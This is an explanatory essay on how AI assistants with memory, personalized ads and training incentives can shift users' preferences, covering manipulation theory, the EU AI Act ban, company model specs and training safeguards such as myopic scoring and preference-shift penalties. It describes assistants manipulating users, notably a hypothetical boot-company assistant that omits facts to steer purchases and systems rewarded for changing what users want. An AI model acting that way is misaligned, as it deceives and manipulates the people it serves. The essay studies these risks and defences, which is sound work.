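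Sharma and colleagues found no conversation in this sample where the user had visibly adopted a distorted value judgement. But they could have detected one only if the user had recognized the problem and mentioned it in the same conversation, and users whose values really had shifted would be among the least likely to do that.

The ratings come from a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations in which users had clicked thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion had a higher thumbs-up rate than average. Approval was well below average where users showed signs of having acted against their values or made an inauthentic judgement, but those signs often included regret. Users who had apparently come to believe something false still gave a thumbs up more often than average.

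A person who asks for a verdict and gets one will often be pleased, so the high ratings don't show that people enjoy having their judgement distorted. Sharma and colleagues also don't know how the same users would have rated a more careful answer. They did test a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, giving it up to 32 answers to each of 360 artificial prompts that invited problematic ones. The answers it picked were about as likely to be problematic as the rest, so training on its scores would do little to discourage the behaviour.

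The researchers define values as lasting principles, so the study doesn't cover a taste for short answers. The study comes closest to preference construction when someone doesn't know what to think of a partner's behaviour, asks Claude and accepts the reply. A different assistant might have left that person with a different view. But the researchers examined each conversation separately, so they couldn't see whether the view lasted or whether memory carried it into the next chat.

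### Advertising that can draw on memory

OpenAI began showing ads in ChatGPT in early 2026. By the end of August, the ads were earning at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). In October, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reported that the ads reached 89 countries and that over 100,000 advertisers had used them so far.

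Pogorelec (2026), in *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about*, describes how ads in ChatGPT work as of August. They appear on the free plan and on Go, a low-cost plan. The system first chooses ads by the topic of the current conversation and the user's general location and device type. OpenAI then asks users whether they want personalized ads. According to an OpenAI help page, if a user agrees and has memory switched on, ChatGPT may save and use memories and refer to recent chats when it selects an ad. OpenAI did not initially offer personalized ads in the European Economic Area or Switzerland.

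According to Search Engine Roundtable's *OpenAI ChatGPT Ads Go Live With User Ad Controls*, the ad system also keeps a list of the user's interests and updates it as the user responds to ads. A settings screen shown in OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* lets users view these interests and switch off the use of past chats and memory.

OpenAI says that ads don't influence ChatGPT's answers and that advertisers can't see chats or memories. If so, the answers aren't slanted like those of the persuasive book-selling chatbot that Salvi and colleagues tested. But an ad can influence a user without changing the answer above it. According to *Ads in ChatGPT*, an OpenAI help page for advertisers, the system selects ads for "expected relevance and outcomes". If outcomes include clicks or purchases, the system may have an incentive to influence what people want.

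Besides affecting self-image, as Summers and colleagues found, personalized ads could also reinforce a doubtful memory. Someone whose assistant has stored the memory "User likes Nirvana" might see an ad for band T-shirts, click on it out of curiosity and gain a matching entry in their list of interests. The system would then have two records of the same guess. OpenAI's published terms don't show how often this happens.

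The line between answers and ads may also blur. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced a test of Sponsored Agents, business-sponsored chatbots that users can talk to after clicking an ad. This is much closer to the bookshop experiment because the user talks to the advertiser's own chatbot.

### Moving a profile to another assistant

Android Authority's *Gemini launches memory and chat import feature* points out that memory also gives users a reason to stay with one company, because leaving means starting again with an assistant that knows nothing about them. Competitors have responded by letting people bring their profiles along. In *Make the switch* (2026), Google promises to transfer a user's "key preferences, relationships, and personal context" to Gemini. Anthropic had already introduced a similar feature for Claude, according to The Decoder's *Google's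 new Gemini update makes it easy to import memories*.

The user copies a prompt from the new assistant, runs it in the old one, and pastes the summary into the new one. For people leaving ChatGPT, Engadget's *Here's how to switch from ChatGPT to Claude without losing any information* suggests using the slower Thinking mode, which produces a more thorough summary. Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps* explains that Gemini can also import complete chat histories from ChatGPT and Claude.

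A summary of this kind condenses notes that were already condensed, so a word like "today" can be lost at either step. It also hides where the notes came from. ChatGPT may have written "prefers short answers" without being asked, but the user submits the line to Claude, so an audit of Claude's memories could count it as something the user asked the system to remember.

On the other hand, people who move their profile to a new assistant can read the whole summary and delete lines before pasting it. Most people probably have few other occasions to read it. A full chat history also includes the old assistant's replies, so a well-designed system could detect that the user had rarely received a long answer.

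Researchers could learn from people who switch assistants without importing anything, because they start with another company's defaults. If their preference for short answers then fades, the old assistant may have been sustaining it. But people choose whether to switch and what to import, so those who start afresh may differ in other ways from those who bring their profiles.

### Comparisons that only companies can make

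People who donate years of chats for money are unlikely to be typical users. Participants in the Prolific collection needed at least 100 conversations and 90 days of active use, which excludes casual users. Two thirds of Zaman and Hoque's donors were men, and more than three quarters were under 35. Users also choose whether to rate conversations, and those who do may click mainly when an answer is very good or very bad.

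A larger and more representative sample would give better estimates of how often ChatGPT saves memories without being asked, but it still couldn't show what the same people would have wanted if they had used a different assistant or none.

The companies could come much closer to answering that question. OpenAI already gives different versions of ChatGPT to separate groups of users. It also released its 2026 memory system to paying users in the United States weeks before other users. With the full histories of both groups, it could check whether their requests and choices diverged after the change. OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (October 2026) announced more tools for measuring the effect of ads on behalf of advertisers, so the company has experience with this kind of question.

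Outside researchers can't run the same comparison on donated files. Dash and colleagues list chats, ratings and the model's name among the files' contents, but not the user's test group.

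## How philosophers, users and lawmakers separate manipulation from help

Teachers, friends and good shop staff all change what people want, usually without wronging anyone. If every way of presenting options shapes preferences to some extent, a rule against shaping them would ban every assistant, so a safeguard has to distinguish acceptable influence from unacceptable influence.

Suppose a new hiker who cares mostly about colour asks an assistant about boots. The assistant explains that feet swell on long walks and that a narrow boot can bruise the toes downhill. The hiker starts to care about width and buys a wider pair. Another hiker, who likes light shoes, uses an assistant owned by a company that sells heavy leather boots. For months, the assistant mentions ankle support whenever a trail comes up and never mentions weight. Everything it tells the hiker is true. The hiker comes to want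 leather boots and happily buys a pair from the company.

Most people would probably call the first case teaching and the second manipulation, although both hikers have new preferences and both are pleased. A useful test should classify them the same way. It should also give a sensible result when nobody planned the influence, as with our user's stored line "prefers short answers".

### Hidden influence

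In a well-known definition, Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum describe manipulation as hidden influence. A manipulator intentionally and covertly influences someone's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) quotes this definition. It gives the expected answer for the boots, because the first hiker can see the explanation and argue with it, while the second doesn't know that the assistant has been favouring leather.

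People can know that someone is manipulating them. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, give the example of a guilt trip, which can work on a person who fully recognizes it. They treat secrecy as a useful but sometimes misleading warning sign of manipulation. Ashton and Franklin also reject the idea that manipulation has to be hidden.

It also matters what is hidden. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman favour a broad legal definition of subliminal influence, which covers people who are unaware of the attempt to influence them, of how it works or of its effect on their decisions and values. The first hiker knows that the assistant explained something, but may not notice that width now matters more to them than durability because the assistant never mentioned durability. The same happened to the shoppers whose recommendation tool asked about only some attributes. On the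 broadest reading of the definition, much honest teaching is partly hidden.

The definition also requires intent, which is hard to attribute to software. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman describe a test that doesn't depend on what goes on inside the system. A system aims for an outcome if it could have acted otherwise, can recognize the outcome, predicts that its action will bring the outcome about, and benefits from it. An assistant trained on boot sales might meet all four conditions. Ana's assistant, which turned a coin toss into a lasting taste for short answers, does not, because it made no prediction about her future tastes and had nothing to gain from changing them. An assistant that the boot company picked from ten versions because it sold the most might also fail the test, since it needn't predict anything about hikers' tastes.

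### Reasons and motives

El-Sayed and colleagues put more weight on how the influence works. Rational persuasion gives people relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to weaken people's control over their own decisions. They also use bioethicist Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby's distinction between influence that bypasses reason, by working outside a person's awareness, and influence that counters reason, by stirring up feelings that the person notices but that go against their better judgement. A guilt trip counters reason, so it counts as manipulation under this approach.

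The explanation about width is a clear case of rational persuasion. The leather assistant is harder to classify because each of its remarks is also a relevant fact. The fault is that the hiker hears about ankle support forty times and never about weight, a pattern that somebody reviewing one conversation at a time would miss. El-Sayed and colleagues warn that long interactions allow persuasion in steps too small to notice. They also concede that the distinction between rational persuasion and manipulation is hard to maintain in practice, since a fitness coach can cite good evidence for exercise and shame a client about their body in the same session.

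Defaults are a harder case because they can change a user's taste without giving any reasons. If that were enough to count as manipulation, every default would be manipulative, even a very good one. McKenzie and colleagues would reply that a user who takes a default as a hint is reasoning, and often reasoning well. But then the test depends on whether the hint is good, which we can't judge just by asking whether the user was reasoning.

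Engineers also can't identify a bias from behaviour alone. In *Recognising the importance of preference change*, Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) cite a formal result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann. It shows that watching what people do can't reveal both what they want and how rational they are without assumptions about what is good for them or sensible. A hiker who buys leather boots may love leather and be choosing well, or may still prefer light shoes and be choosing badly. The sales record is the same in both cases, so a monitoring system needs other evidence to tell whether the assistant exploited a weakness.

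Perhaps it is easier to ask whom the influence serves. Behavioural scientists use the word *sludge* for techniques designed to serve the influencer rather than the person influenced, such as making a subscription slow and confusing to cancel. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) describes a version called *preference laundering*, in which a system's objectives gradually become the user's preferences over a long interaction. The leather assistant does this, so by the time the hiker asks for leather boots, the company can truthfully report that it is giving the customer what they want.

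However, a shop that stocks wide boots also profits when its assistant explains why width matters, and the profit doesn't make the explanation less helpful. A commercial motive is a reason to look more closely, but it doesn't prove manipulation. The absence of a motive is even weaker evidence of help, because Ana's taste changed without one. Real companies could have a small motive even in a case like Ana's, since short answers cost less to produce.

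### Agreement before and after

If neither secrecy nor motive gives a reliable answer, we might leave the decision to the person whose preferences are changing. Ashton and Franklin suggest that a system that could predict how a recommendation would change someone might ask for consent first. They compare this to film ratings, which warn viewers about a film's contents in advance. An assistant might tell the first hiker, "If I explain how boots fit, you may start caring about width." Few people would object. The second hiker would probably refuse if asked to spend six months learning to want the company's boots.

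This works best for a single, predictable change. The leather assistant made dozens of tiny changes, and a hiker could reasonably accept each one but object to their combined effect. Asking about every change would also overwhelm people, and they would soon agree without reading.

Some changes are hard to judge in advance, even with an honest warning. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul argues that people can't properly assess certain choices, such as whether to have a child, by imagining the result. Only the experience teaches them what it is like, and it may also change what they care about. Someone deciding whether to use an AI companion every day may be in a similar position, as may someone who asks an assistant to help them become more ambitious. They can accept the risk of changing without knowing what they will think of the change.

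Asking people afterwards whether they approve of the change solves that problem but creates a worse one. The second hiker now likes leather boots, so they are glad of the change. A system that changes people thoroughly enough will get their approval, so if approval afterwards were sufficient, the most effective manipulators would pass the test most easily.

Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) shows why contentment can be poor evidence even without a manipulator. In the fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. Elster calls this an adaptive preference, meaning a want that adjusts to what is available without the person intending it. He contrasts it with character planning, in which people set out to change their own tastes. A user who stops wanting long answers because none ever arrive is in much the same position, and will say yes when the assistant asks whether short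 answers are still fine.

We can make the test stricter by telling people how they formed the preference before asking whether they endorse it. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues discuss Ben Colburn's argument that unconscious influence threatens autonomy because it prevents people from correctly understanding why they have their preferences. The first hiker loses nothing by hearing the full story, but the second might be annoyed to learn that the assistant deliberately left out the shoes' weight, and might want to try on a lighter pair.

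The bookshop experiment came close to this test, and most of the people who had kept a promoted book still wanted it after learning about the promotion. But they may not have deeply endorsed their choice, since people can keep liking something after learning where the liking came from, as they did after the blind choices between faces. A preference that survives an explanation of its origins is better tested than one nobody examined, but the explanation can't return people to the position they were in before the preference formed.

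### Preferences about preferences

Meta-preferences seem to offer a solution because they tend to change more slowly than ordinary preferences. Ashton and Franklin note that a nearby fast-food restaurant may change what someone wants for lunch without changing their wish to be healthy. People can also enjoy a film while wishing they didn't. An assistant that learned only from what people enjoyed would recommend more of these guilty pleasures, while one that also knew about the wish might not.

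Franklin, Ashton and colleagues add *preference-change preferences*, which are about how a preference forms rather than what it ends up being. I might be happy to come to like opera by going to performances, but not by being hypnotized. This test separates the two hikers better than the others do. Both might be content to end up with sturdier boots, but most people want an adviser to tell them relevant facts, and few want one to leave facts out to sell them something. The test doesn't depend on whether the second hiker likes leather now.

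The case of short answers is less clear. Most users probably have no view on whether an assistant should be allowed to get them used to short answers, and may not care. If they don't care, correcting the drift in their preferences is a low priority, unless the short answers omit something important, as they did in the tests with stored preferences for brevity.

Meta-preferences don't remove the circularity, though. Ashton and Franklin acknowledge that a recommender could set out to change a user's meta-preferences and then change their preferences with permission. The leather company's assistant could spend the first month praising people who trust expert advice and don't fuss over details. A hiker persuaded by this might then welcome its guidance. Appealing to people's views about their meta-preferences doesn't help, because an assistant could influence those too.

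A system might guard against this by recording meta-preferences early and holding to them, but that risks locking in the meta-preferences themselves. People sometimes change their minds about what kind of person to be, and Ashton and Franklin consider it a harm if a system denies someone a change they want. A weak meta-preference also shouldn't automatically override a strong ordinary preference, according to Franklin, Ashton and colleagues. Someone who vaguely feels they ought to like long, difficult answers may still be right to ask for short ones.

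Many philosophers and economists try to settle such conflicts by asking what people would want if they were well informed, under no pressure and had time to reflect. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues point out that this standard itself contains a meta-preference, since some people believe their true preferences emerge in emotional moments rather than calm ones. A company that uses the standard is therefore choosing to trust what its users want when calm over what they want when emotional.

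### What users say they want

Surveys could at least show which kinds of influence people accept. In a 2021 study, Anastasia Kozyreva and colleagues surveyed representative online samples of just over 1,000 people each in Germany, Britain and the United States. They asked how acceptable people found various personalized services and the collection and use of various kinds of personal data. People objected to personalized political campaigning and to the use of sensitive information. Germans and Britons also objected to personalized news. Depending on the country, 64% to 75% of people rated personalized services more acceptable, on average, than collecting personal data.

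The survey came before assistants with long-term memory, and people who accept a personalized service haven't necessarily agreed to let it change their tastes. The gap between the two sets of ratings is also a reason to read such surveys with caution. A personalized service needs data, so both sets of questions partly describe the same arrangement, yet people judged it more favourably when the question mentioned the service. That may have been sensible, since someone can like a service and dislike the data collection it requires. But a company will presumably find more support for memory if it asks "Would you like answers that fit you?" than if it asks "May we keep notes about you?"

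People's choices may also differ from what they say, as they often did in *PRISM-X*. The order and wording of survey questions can shape the answers, just as a configurator can shape which car someone chooses. Surveys are therefore more useful for finding practices that people reject however the question is asked than for setting a detailed rule about memory.

### Whether to aim at preferences at all

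This might suggest that assistants should aim at something other than preferences. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll, Matija Franklin and Hal Ashton argue that preferences capture human values poorly, and that an AI system should instead meet standards suited to its social role and negotiated by the people affected. A good boot fitter, for example, measures the customer's feet and admits when nothing in the shop fits. We can judge the leather assistant by that standard without consulting the second hiker, so the hiker's new enthusiasm for leather can't excuse the assistant.

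This avoids the circularity for the individual user, but people still have to agree on the standards, and their views have also been shaped by past influences. Role standards also give little guidance on matters such as tone and length, where good advisers differ and so do their clients.

Gârbacea argues that these differences are a reason to learn individual preferences. If 60% of the people who rate answers prefer directness and 40% prefer careful qualification, training on the average produces a direct model that suits the 40% badly. Gârbacea answers the objection that preferences are unstable by arguing that some, such as communication style, are fairly stable, while others should change with the situation, so systems need better models of preferences rather than less personalization. Gârbacea responds to the worry about manipulation by arguing that a single model for everyone also manipulates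 people, by making them more alike.

The last reply uses the word "manipulation" too loosely, since an average has no aim and targets nobody's weaknesses. But the underlying point is sound, because users of a standard assistant get used to its style too, so their tastes change even without personalization. Gârbacea observes that satisfied users of a standard model can't know how much better a personalized one would serve them. By the same reasoning, satisfied users of a personalized assistant can't know what they would have come to like with a different one.

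Gârbacea's solution is *bounded personalization*, which sorts behaviour into three groups. Companies may freely personalize style, tone and length. Sensitive and value-laden topics call for safeguards such as transparency and user control. Factual accuracy and safety information must stay the same for everyone. This rule works well for our vegetarian and finance examples, but length can affect safety. In the test with the generator in the garage, a stored preference for short answers made models drop warnings that were supposed to stay the same for everyone.

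### The EU ban, element by element

Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act bans certain manipulative AI systems. The Act's prohibitions have applied since 2 February 2025, according to Radel-Cormann of the European Audiovisual Observatory. The European Commission adopted non-binding guidance on them on 4 February. A later version, *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), is dated 29 July.

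The ban covers a system only if it meets all of the conditions, as the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, explains in *Prohibited practices*. The table applies the conditions to the leather assistant and to an assistant that has trained a user to like short answers without anyone intending it. The verdicts are estimates because they depend on how courts read the terms.

| What the ban requires | Leather assistant | Unplanned taste for short answers |
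|---|---|---|
| A subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique | Probably, if the company designed the slant | Probably not |
| The aim or effect of materially distorting behaviour | Plausible | Doubtful |
| An appreciably weaker ability to make an informed decision | Plausible, since the hiker never hears about weight | Only where answers omit something important |
| A decision the person would not otherwise have made | Likely, but hard to prove | Hard to prove |
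| Significant harm, or a reasonable likelihood of it | No | Rarely |

The role of intent is confusing. The Commission's original proposal covered only systems intended to modify behaviour, but Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the final text also covers systems that have that effect without intent. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) reads the draft guidelines as requiring no human intent to deceive if the system uses the banned techniques. Yet the technique must be subliminal, deceptive or "purposefully" manipulative. According to Freshfields, another law firm, the guidelines describe purposefully manipulative techniques as those that are designed to influence or control behaviour, or that objectively aim to. Incidental manipulation may fall outside the ban under certain conditions.

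A company that uses a banned kind of technique therefore can't defend itself by saying that it never meant to distort anyone's behaviour. But a stored note that slowly changes a user's taste probably isn't such a technique. The version of the boot assistant that the company kept because it sold the most falls in between. Nobody designed its slant, but a regulator could argue that the assistant objectively aims at sales.

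The requirement that people make a decision they would not otherwise have made is hard to check. As we saw with Ana and Cleo, a regulator can't tell from one hiker's chats what that hiker would have bought with a different assistant. The company could run the comparison, but it has little reason to produce evidence against itself.

For everyday cases, the harm requirement matters most. An unwanted pair of boots isn't a significant harm. The law firm Arthur Cox lists examples from the guidelines that are unlikely to reach the threshold, including AI companions designed to be more engaging without manipulative or deceptive practices. Advertising personalized to a user's preferences isn't inherently manipulative if it complies with the AI Act, data protection law and consumer law. An assistant that gradually persuaded someone to gamble away their savings would be much closer to being banned.

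Franklin, Tomei and Gorman found a different gap in the European Parliament's 2023 draft. The draft covered distortions of behaviour, so a system could change preferences now and cause harmful behaviour much later, with little for a regulator to notice in between. They recommended adding preferences to the text. The final ban still refers to behaviour, so it can apply once a harmful decision follows, but it doesn't make a gradual change of taste unlawful in itself.

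In 2026, EU lawmakers considered adding to Article 5 a ban on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. This does not change the article's conditions for manipulation. A planned Digital Fairness Act could be more relevant to the boot seller, because the Commission's 2025 consultation on it covered manipulative interface design and unfair personalization.

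### The companies' own rules

Companies also write rules for how their models should behave, and these can cover much smaller harms than the law does. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025, 27 October version) forbids the assistant from steering users, directly or indirectly, in pursuit of "an agenda of its own". Steering includes concealing relevant facts and "selective emphasis or omission of certain viewpoints", which is exactly what the leather assistant does. The rule applies without proof of significant harm. Another rule bars the assistant from pursuing revenue for OpenAI as a goal. In OpenAI's example, when a user who is short of money asks about upgrading, the assistant should tell them that the free plan may be enough.

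OpenAI's rules are looser when another company builds on its model, and they give that developer broad latitude. In one of OpenAI's examples, a shop tells the assistant not to bring up competitors and to steer customers towards the shop's own products. The assistant should comply, though the customer at least knows whose shop they are in. OpenAI also forbids the assistant to pursue goals covertly without disclosure and consent "at the relevant authority level", but that level can be the developer's rather than the user's. A boot company's customers therefore couldn't count on much protection from a slanted but truthful assistant unless the company broke OpenAI's separate usage policies or the law. OpenAI is stricter in ChatGPT, where it says third-party customization must not introduce biases or omissions that undermine users' ability to form informed opinions.

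OpenAI's rules allow the short answers our user gets. OpenAI classes many matters of style as guidelines, which the assistant may set aside because of "user history". It also commits to keeping personalization in its own products from overriding any rule above that level. An assistant that notices a run of short answers and keeps giving them is therefore doing its job. It has no agenda, even if its earlier answers produced the history it is now following. OpenAI writes that the goal is "to assist humanity, not to shape it", but if preferences are partly constructed, an assistant can't always assist people without shaping them to some degree.

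OpenAI's rules on reliance come closer to covering slow, unplanned change. In October 2025 it added a section that forbids relationships with users that undermine their "capacity or desire" for relationships with other people. The word "desire" makes this a rule about preferences, and the rule does not require intent. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe the section as discouraging language or behaviour that could contribute to isolation or emotional reliance. For example, a user who asks whether to leave a partner should get help thinking it through rather than a verdict. The notes for the August 2026 update mention changes on teenagers, false premises and the model's limits, but none to the rules on steering.

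Anthropic trains Claude on a constitution, which it treats as the final authority on how Claude should behave. In announcing the current version, Anthropic says it wants Claude to be honest and to treat users as "intelligent adults capable of deciding what is good for them". The details on manipulation and reliance are in the constitution itself. Respecting a user's judgement rules out the leather assistant's method, which depends on keeping the hiker uninformed, but it offers less guidance when the user's idea of what is good for them came partly from Claude.

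Both companies admit that their models don't always follow the rules. Even if the models did, the rules wouldn't fully cover the slow changes, because the rules mostly govern what a model does in a conversation. The slow changes also depend on two things the model doesn't control: what the memory system stores between conversations and which version of the model the company decides to keep.

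## Safeguards in training and testing

A company scores versions of an assistant, first in training and then in tests, to decide which one to keep. Changing what goes into those scores can reduce how much the assistant shapes its users' preferences. Researchers have proposed several ways to do this, but they developed most of them for recommender systems and tested them mainly on simulated users.

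### Scoring one answer at a time

The cheapest safeguard is a short horizon. With a horizon of one answer, training favours the policy

π(s) = argmax_a r(s, a),

which picks the action a with the highest score r in the current situation s and ignores all later scores. In the ten-round example, such a system serves A, because the points it could earn by teaching the user to like C don't count. The developer needs no model of how people's tastes change. Many developers already work roughly this way, since current alignment methods rely heavily on real-time judgements of single responses, according to *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026).

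Scoring a system one answer at a time removes its reason to plan. A language tutor trained this way has no reason to set a dull exercise that helps the pupil next month. *MONA* (2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", still trains on only the next action's reward, but bases that reward on a judgement of where the action will lead. The action's real-world results never affect the score. The tutor could earn points for the exercise because a teacher approves of it, but it couldn't learn by trial and error that dependent pupils give better ratings. The method therefore relies on the teacher's foresight.

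Even with the shortest horizon, a system can have some incentives to influence people, such as an incentive to serve clickbait. Carroll and colleagues also point out that if Bob rates conspiracy content after it has changed his mind, the best policy with a horizon of one is to convert him. Short horizons also don't prevent influence that isn't rewarded, such as the default that gave Ana her taste for short answers. A company also reintroduces a long horizon if it keeps whichever version earned the best ratings over a month.

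Developers can use short horizons now, and anyone training an assistant on one person's ratings has good reason to start with them. Short horizons prevent the assistant from slowly cultivating that person's taste for C, but the developer has to look for other kinds of influence separately.

### Waiting before asking for a rating

A short horizon also misses harm that appears after people have acted on the advice. *Position* (2026), which argues for optimizing language models for users' well-being, proposes measuring delayed outcomes such as regret and progress towards goals. In *RLHS* (2025), Liang, Hu and colleagues had already trained models on simulated judgements of such outcomes.

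In the main test, a chatbot advises a customer who can't see the products' specifications. The customer, played by a larger model, decides whether to buy. The larger model then simulates what happens next, such as the customer discovering that a television lacks the 8K resolution they needed, before giving feedback. The simulated outcome doesn't depend on what the chatbot claimed, so the chatbot gains nothing by raising false hopes.

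Liang and colleagues used small Llama models to compare this with ordinary training on immediate ratings. As training on immediate ratings went on, simulated customers grew more satisfied, but their purchases got worse. The researchers then had 200 people shop with one chatbot or the other.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating straight after the chat, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
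| Average rating after learning the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate, based on whether buyers returned the item | 64% | 23% |

The ratings straight after the chat were almost identical, so an A/B test that counted only those would have missed the problem.

But the researchers told each participant what the product had to do, so participants' preferences could not change during the experiment. Rating in hindsight corrected false beliefs about televisions, but it may make things worse when tastes change. After ten rounds of C, a delayed rating would favour C by far more than ratings given during those rounds.

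Delayed ratings from real users are harder to collect. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave eight people a browser extension that prompted them to rate conversations with chatbots, and to rate them again when a related email arrived. Participants rated 71 of 182 conversations a second time, on average 44 hours after the first. Trust ratings changed for 40 of these conversations, falling for 32. One participant had confidently passed on ChatGPT's description of a workplace policy before a colleague explained that the policy no longer applied. Trust was the only one of five measures that changed significantly (p = 0.045), but this is weak evidence because the study had only eight participants and tested five measures. The study didn't train a model on the ratings.

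Collecting such ratings takes time and reduces users' privacy, because the software has to detect when someone has acted on an answer. Developers could still use them now for advice with a checkable result. Questions about events help, such as whether recommended boots fitted or whether the user had to rewrite a drafted email. Asking users six months later whether they still like short answers does not protect against an assistant that taught them that preference.

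### Penalizing the change

If a system's influence can distort even a delayed rating, a developer could penalize the influence itself. The penalty would apply to the *induced preference shift*, the part of a change in preference that the system caused, measured against a stated baseline.

Over ten rounds, C beats A by 6.4 points to 6.0 and raises the user's liking for C by 0.8. If the developer subtracts λ points for each unit of shift, C is worth

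6.4 − 0.8λ,

and A is still worth 6.0. A therefore wins when λ is above 0.5.

That penalty fails over a longer horizon. After 20 rounds C leads by 4.4 points, but the shift is still 0.8 because liking for C has reached its maximum, so λ would have to exceed 5.5 to keep A ahead. The developer can fix this by penalizing the shift in every round. Once liking for C has risen by 0.8, each serving of C scores 0.4 points more than A, and a penalty of 0.5 per unit of shift cancels that advantage. Serving C never makes up the points lost in the early rounds, so A stays ahead over any horizon.

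Before they published the dynamic-reward model, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, tested a penalty that also adds up over time. They first trained a model on records of what users saw and chose, so that it could predict how users' preferences would develop under a new recommender. They then chose some "safe" preferences for comparison and measured the distance as

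D = Σ_t [r_t(u_t) − r_t(u_t^safe)].

Here r_t(u_t) is the value of the item chosen at step t, measured by the user's preferences at that step, and r_t(u_t^safe) is the same item's value measured by the safe preferences. If the safe preferences are the user's initial preferences, ten rounds of C give a distance of 6.4 − 2.0 = 4.4.

The researchers tested this on simulated users who drift towards tastes that are easier to satisfy. They counted as safe both the users' initial preferences and those the users would have developed if shown random items. The penalized recommender had to score well by both of these sets and by the users' current preferences. The table shows how users' chosen items scored by each standard.

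| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Preferences after random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without a penalty, the long-horizon recommender led users to items that were worth nothing by their original tastes. The short-horizon one moved users in the same direction, but less. Adding the penalty to the long-horizon recommender raised the total of the three scores from 6.33 to 16.05, which is unsurprising because the penalized recommender was trained to maximize that total. Engagement fell from 7.49 to 5.28, or about 30%. Carroll and colleagues call this loss slight, but most companies would resist it.

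Those figures come from training with the users' true reactions, which no company has. When the researchers trained the penalized recommender on their learned model of users instead, it did nearly as well, with a true total of 15.52. The learned model was less accurate for the unpenalized recommender trained the same way, estimating a total of 7.17 when the true total was 3.36. Its estimates ranked the two recommenders correctly but badly understated the harm from the unpenalized one.

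The method also depends on an assumed formula for how preferences produce choices. The estimates held up when that formula was somewhat wrong, but an assistant's real users could differ from the simulated ones in many other ways. Ashton and Franklin object that a penalty applies even to changes the user welcomes. For example, it would penalize an assistant for teaching a hiker that boot width matters.

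For now, a developer could use the prediction step to warn of changes in one narrow preference, such as answer length. Training against the penalty would be premature until the model of users has correctly predicted the results of a randomized experiment.

### What to compare the user with

The size of the penalty means little until the developer picks a baseline. The table compares ten servings of A with ten of C under three baselines, using the version of the penalty that applies once, at the end, to a shift in either direction.

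| Baseline | Liking for C under the baseline | Shift from serving C | Shift from serving A | When A wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | Penalty above 0.5 |
| A non-personalized assistant that serves A and C equally often | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 | Never |
| Last month's preferences, after earlier servings had raised liking to 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | Penalty above 7.5 |

The first baseline matches the intuitive idea of leaving people alone, but it is hard to apply to an assistant because nobody would develop a taste in AI answers without using an AI. Carroll and colleagues used random recommendations as a stand-in for having no recommender. For an assistant, this might mean choosing the length of each answer at random, but that would also influence what users get used to.

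With the second baseline, the penalty backfires. Five servings of C from a standard assistant would have raised the user's liking for C to 0.7. Serving only A leaves the user further from 0.7 than serving only C does, so a larger penalty widens C's lead. An assistant that respects a user's unusual taste would be penalized for not making that user more like everybody else.

Using last month's preferences as the baseline requires only old records, but it ignores any influence the assistant had before then. If earlier servings have raised liking for C from 0.2 to 0.6, ten more servings of C score 9.0 points, compared with 6.0 for A, and only the remaining rise of 0.4 counts as a shift. Updating the baseline every month would protect whatever taste the assistant had produced so far.

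Kanwal and Tran say that the right baseline depends on the setting, and that a teaching system, for example, might have to match the influence of a human tutor. For a general assistant, the non-personalized version is probably the most useful baseline for testing, because a company can observe it by leaving personalization off for some users. But comparing against it shows only what personalization adds, and the table is a good reason not to train a system to stay close to that version.

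### Removing the reward for changing someone

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, avoid setting a penalty by dividing the system's surroundings into ordinary parts and *delicate* ones. Delicate parts, such as a user's preferences, are easy to manipulate and hard to write a sensible reward for. When the system scores an action, it counts the effects that run through the ordinary parts and treats the delicate parts as if they had developed under some default.

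In one example, an agent is trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The short route is worth 10 points when clear, but a person is blocking it. The long route is worth 1 point. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and takes the short route. The path-specific agent scores the short route as if the person were still standing there, which makes it worth nothing, so it takes the long route. If the person falls in by accident, the path-specific agent takes the short route.

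In the ten-round example, the system scores every serving of C at 0.2, which is how much the user would like it without the system's influence. Ten rounds of C then total 2.0, well below the 6.0 for A. If the user learns to like C from a friend, the system can start serving it. But it will also start serving C if its own earlier answers changed the user by accident, so this method wouldn't have helped Ana.

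Developers can't get such scores directly from experiments if the effects take more than one step. They would need a user who had received C but kept the taste they would have had without it, and no such person exists. Farquhar and colleagues suggest three substitutes: simulating the user under a trusted default policy, applying a rule for how tastes usually develop, or freezing the user's preferences as they are at each decision.

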